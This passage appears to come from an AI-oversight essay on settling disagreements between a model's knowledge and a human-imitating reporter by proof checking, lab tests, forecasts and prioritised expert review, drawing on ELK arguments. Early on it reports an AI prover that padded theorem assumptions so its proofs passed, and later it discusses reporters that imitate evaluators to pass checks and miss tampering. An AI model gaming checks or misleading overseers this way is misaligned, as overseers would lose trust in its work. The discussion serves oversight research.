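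A valid proof can still prove the wrong statement. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) translated 20 research papers on optimization into Lean with AI agents, which took 11 to 275 million tokens per paper. Lean accepted everything, but human experts found that 21 of the 494 formal statements did not match the papers. Ilin had a similar problem. When the AI could not prove a step, it tended to add the step to the theorem's assumptions, and with enough assumptions any statement can be proved. By the fourth day there were 42 assumptions. The finished theorem has 12.

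This risk is small for a short, famous question such as whether the matrix multiplication exponent is 2. It is larger for a question about a physical system, which may need dozens of new definitions.

Formal checking can also expose human mistakes. The system in *Beyond the Library* (2026) found a gap in a proof that had appeared at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

### Computations, experiments and waiting

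Some answers, such as a counterexample or a password, are easy to test once someone has found them. For example, Valsorda's check of the elliptic-curve seeds needed far less work than Claude's search. A claim that something does not exist is rarely this easy to test, because no single computation can confirm it.

Laboratory tests can settle questions about the physical world. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes tests of small proteins, each meant to attach to one of five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialized models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), says that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized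 design program, reported a 19% success rate.

If overseers had accepted the verdict "this design will bind" for all 322, they would have been wrong 89% of the time. This figure doesn't measure M's accuracy, because nobody read such a verdict from the model and other programs helped choose the designs. But it shows why overseers would lose little by abstaining here. Nobody would use an untested protein anyway, and the laboratory found a working one for about every nine it tested.

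The yield was much higher when the models redesigned parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 new sequences for the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 (70%) bound. Of 272 redesigned pieces of therapeutic antibodies, 179 (66%) did. However, a binding test shows only whether a protein binds, and finding out whether it is a safe and effective drug takes years of further trials.

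A flagged forecast can be settled just by waiting for the outcome. The questions in the Metaculus tournaments resolved within months, while the British study of breast screening required 39 months of follow-up. The outcome may come too late for the decision that prompted the question, but it still shows which candidate feature was right.

### Expert study with AI assistance

When none of these routes is available, experts can study the question and the model's arguments themselves. A typical problem in the physics test by Chandra and colleagues takes a world expert about a day or less. But models can produce arguments faster than experts can read them, and many of the arguments are wrong.

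Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many arguments experts must read for each valid one they find. Let $p$ be the share of arguments that are valid. An automatic filter rejects a share $t$ of the invalid arguments and, by mistake, a share $f$ of the valid ones. The number of reviews per valid argument is then

$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-t)}{p(1-f)}$$

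If one argument in ten is valid, experts without a filter read ten arguments for each valid one. On a set of research-level problems, the best version of Nie and colleagues' filter using one small model rejected 62% of invalid solutions and at most 5% of valid ones. At those rates, experts would read between four and five arguments for each valid one.

One component of the filter splits a solution into smaller and smaller parts and searches each for possible errors. Another then checks whether each suspected error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Across three benchmarks, people had to review 46% fewer invalid solutions with the filter than with a simple vote among AI judges, and 57% fewer after further training. When Nie and colleagues ran the filter on 11 OpenAI preprints, it found mistakes in all of them.

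A filter saves experts time but does not settle the question. It may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the argument. The experts would then see only the errors that both missed, which are probably the hardest to notice.

| Route | Price | Delay | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a known proof into Lean | About 50 hours of supervision and $200 for Ilin | Ten days for Ilin | The formal statement may not match the question |
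| Finding a new proof | About $10,000 per success in *FrontierMath Erdős* | Unpredictable | Most attempts fail |
| Repeating a computation | Usually small | Usually short | Both programs may share a mistake |
| Laboratory test | A physical sample of every design | Time to make and test the samples | The test covers only one property |
| Waiting for events | Almost nothing | Months to decades | The answer may come too late |
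| Expert study | About a day per physics problem | A day or more | Experts may adopt the model's mistakes |

### Questions with no such route

Some questions have no practical check. Suppose a government asks whether a new law will leave people better off in fifty years. It needs the answer long before then, and even after fifty years nobody can see what would have happened without the law. Forecasters can settle parts of the question sooner, such as the law's effect on wages after two years, but the long-run effects may depend on things that have not begun by then.

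In conceptual research, there is often nothing to compute or measure. If a model argues that a popular definition of "harm" is confused, or that a plan for training safe AI rests on a mistaken idea, experts may only be able to think the argument over and see whether they agree. Their conclusion is a better-informed version of H, and it could still be wrong.

People could test a third group of questions only by taking the risk they are worried about. The vault's overseers, for example, could carry out a plan to find out whether it loses the diamond. A simulation helps only if it includes the weakness that the plan exploits.

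### A queue for 40 checks

Even when flags can be checked, experts may not have time to check them all. In the running example, 1,000 questions produce 320 flags, and M is right on 285 of them. Suppose each check takes one week of expert time and the overseers have enough for 40 checks. If they chose flags at random, they would settle one in eight and recover about 36 of the 285 correct answers, leaving about 249 withheld.

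In reality, flags differ in how much the answer is worth and how long it takes to check. These invented figures divide the 320 flags into five kinds:

| Kind of flag | Number | Value of each answer | Time per check | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuable, quick to check | 20 | 10 | Half a week | 200 |
| Valuable, slow to check | 40 | 10 | Two weeks | 400 |
| Minor, quick to check | 100 | 1 | Half a week | 100 |
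| Minor, slow to check | 100 | 1 | Two weeks | 100 |
| Valuable, no known check | 60 | 10 | – | 600 |

A check produces the right answer whichever candidate had it, so the total value at stake is 1,400. How much the overseers recover in 40 weeks depends on the order in which they work:

| Order of checking | Flags settled | Value recovered | Share of value still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, among checkable flags | About 31 | 94 | 93% |
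| Quickest first | 80 | 200 | 86% |
| Most valuable first | About 27 | 267 | 81% |
| Most value per week first | 35 | 350 | 75% |

The best order recovers nearly four times as much as the random one. In the best order, the 20 valuable flags that are quick to check come first and take ten weeks, and 15 of the valuable slow ones fill the other thirty weeks. Checking the quickest flags first settles more than twice as many questions, but most of those questions matter very little.

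The figures also give a rough idea of how much reviewing is worth doing. With 90 weeks, the overseers could settle every valuable question that has a check. Settling the 200 minor ones would take another 250 weeks and add only 200 to the value recovered. No amount of reviewing would recover the 600 in the bottom row of the first table.

### Each settled flag is a new trusted label

Settling a flagged question also gives the overseers a trusted label on a statement where the candidates differ. They lacked such labels when they first had to choose between M and H.

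If the overseers check five unrelated flags, M wins the majority about 99% of the time, given its 89% success rate on flagged questions:

| Flags checked | Chance that M wins the majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 97% |
| 5 | 98.9% |
| 9 | 99.9% |

These are the chances before the checks begin. Afterwards, the overseers' confidence should depend on the margin of wins. Each check that a candidate wins multiplies the odds that it is M by 285/35, or about 8, and each loss divides them by the same amount. From even odds, a result of 3 to 2 leaves the overseers 89% sure, and 5 to 0 makes them almost certain. Even if they had started by favoring H, with only a 30% probability on the right candidate, a three-win lead for that candidate would raise the probability to over 99%.

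The calculation assumes that the overseers know the 89%, but in practice they would have to estimate it from the same checks. Five wins out of five show which candidate is probably better on flagged questions, but it would not be very surprising for a candidate that is right only 60% of the time to win all five. If M won 36 of 40 randomly chosen checks, its true success rate would probably be between 77% and 96%. Even at 77%, returning M's verdict is better than abstaining if a wrong answer does up to about three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

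The overseers could then stop abstaining on the remaining flags of the same kind. In the version with equal checks, that would release about 249 correct answers and 31 wrong ones, many more than the overseers could settle directly through the queue.

Ranking flags by value per week recovers the most answers, but it may give a biased estimate of M's record. It selects only valuable questions, most of them quick to check, and M may do better or worse on those than on the rest. Spending perhaps ten of the forty weeks on randomly chosen flags would give a fairer estimate while recovering only somewhat fewer answers. The checks should also cover unrelated subjects, because five flags that all depend on the same theorem amount to a single test.

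The same labels help when there are many candidates. If each checked question splits the remaining candidates evenly, ten checks could in principle reduce 1,024 candidates to one. But M is sometimes wrong, so the overseers should not discard a candidate after a single disagreement with M.

### Do checkable flags resemble the others?

A random sample of checked flags can't include the ones nobody can check. M's record on mathematics may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the effects of a law over fifty years. There is reason to expect the record to overstate that accuracy, since developers can train models intensively on tasks that can be graded automatically, such as mathematics and programming, and have no comparable way to train them on questions that can't.

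Suppose M is right on 89% of the flags that can be checked but on only 60% of the 60 that can't. If the overseers trusted M on those 60 as well, they would return 36 right answers and 24 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, that is worse than abstaining, and no later check would reveal the mistake.

Overseers can partly test whether the record carries over. They could identify M using only quick checks, predict how it will do on the slow ones, and then run the slow ones. They could also use old forecasts, since a question about the next five years can't be checked today but can be later. If M's accuracy falls steadily as checks get harder, the overseers have good reason to keep abstaining on the questions that are hardest to check. If its accuracy holds steady, they have some reason to trust M on those questions, though they are still extrapolating.

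In the "quirky" models of Mallen and colleagues, probes trained on easy problems usually worked on harder ones. This is somewhat encouraging, though the researchers had trained the correct answers into the models.

### A candidate that imitates better evaluators

Checks could also lead the overseers to the wrong candidate. The Alignment Research Center considered proposals that use a series of evaluators, each with more time or better tools than the last. The evaluators' judgments would eventually converge on the truth. Developers would train a reporter on the verdicts of the first $N$ evaluators and hope that it generalizes to the truth.

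The center objects that the reporter may instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat further along the series. In the vault example, the first evaluator might only watch the video, the tenth might inspect the camera's software, and the twentieth might have AI assistants examine every circuit. If the developers have verdicts from the first twenty evaluators, a reporter that imitates the fiftieth can pass every test they can set, but it will fail on any tampering that the fiftieth would miss.

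The same could happen with flags. Besides M and H, a model might contain a feature that tracks what experts would conclude after a thorough check. On questions where checks reliably find the truth, the model's best guess about the experts' conclusion is its own answer. No number of checks on those questions could separate this feature from M, because the two would agree even when M is wrong and differ only on questions where a check would mislead people.

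One proposal was to mark each verdict with the number of the evaluator who gave it. The reporter would then have to learn how judgments change from earlier evaluators to later ones, including the early evaluators' mistakes, and developers could ask for the verdict of a very late evaluator. The Alignment Research Center doubted that this would work, because the reporter would probably learn how the verdicts in its training data came about, and a number that no real evaluator had might produce nonsense. For example, the reporter might treat the number as a typo.

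A better reply, for the policy studied here, is to keep both candidates that remain after the checks eliminate H. The overseers return whatever the two agree on, and disagreement between them still raises a flag. This preserves most of the benefit of the checks, provided that the search found M as a separate candidate.

The objection matters more for some subjects than others. When a question has a correctly stated Lean proof, a check can hardly mislead, so an imitator of better evaluators is as useful as M. The danger is in cases like the vault, where the system being examined may be able to interfere with the check.

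### Can human understanding keep up?

Christiano and colleagues doubt that people can be taught everything a model knows, because training adjusts a model in whatever way improves its predictions, while science changes human understanding only through steps that people can follow, such as experiments and arguments. There is no reason to expect the two to acquire the same knowledge for the same effort, even if people have honest AI assistants.

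If people learn more slowly than models do, overseers will face a growing backlog. Suppose they can check 40 of 320 flags at first, and the number of flags doubles every year while reviewing capacity grows by half. After three years they can check 135 of 2,560 flags, so the share they can check falls from 12.5% to about 5%.

Christiano and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that people can examine the finished model instead of rediscovering what it knows. They imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, with enough computing power to run it. Working out the rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but by studying the running program we might learn how its parts match the everyday world within a few years. The right match might be obvious once someone found it.

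They are not satisfied with this reply because it doesn't explain how people would recognize the right match. Without that explanation, a search for the match could again produce a reporter that tells people what they expect to hear. They also considered letting a search choose the changes to human beliefs that most improve people's predictions. But the picture of the world that predicts best might not include familiar things such as diamonds and robbers, and people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was safe.

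People can settle many flags without understanding what the model knows. Lean can confirm a proof that no human has read, and a laboratory can show that a protein binds even if nobody can explain why. Identifying M also takes far less reviewing than settling every flag. The precision of M's record depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of flags, so 36 wins in 40 random checks are almost as informative about 32,000 checkable flags as about 320. A growing backlog therefore doesn't prevent overseers from choosing a candidate, as long as checkable questions keep appearing in every subject where they want answers. If models move into subjects where no check exists, the record stops growing there, and adding reviewers would not help.
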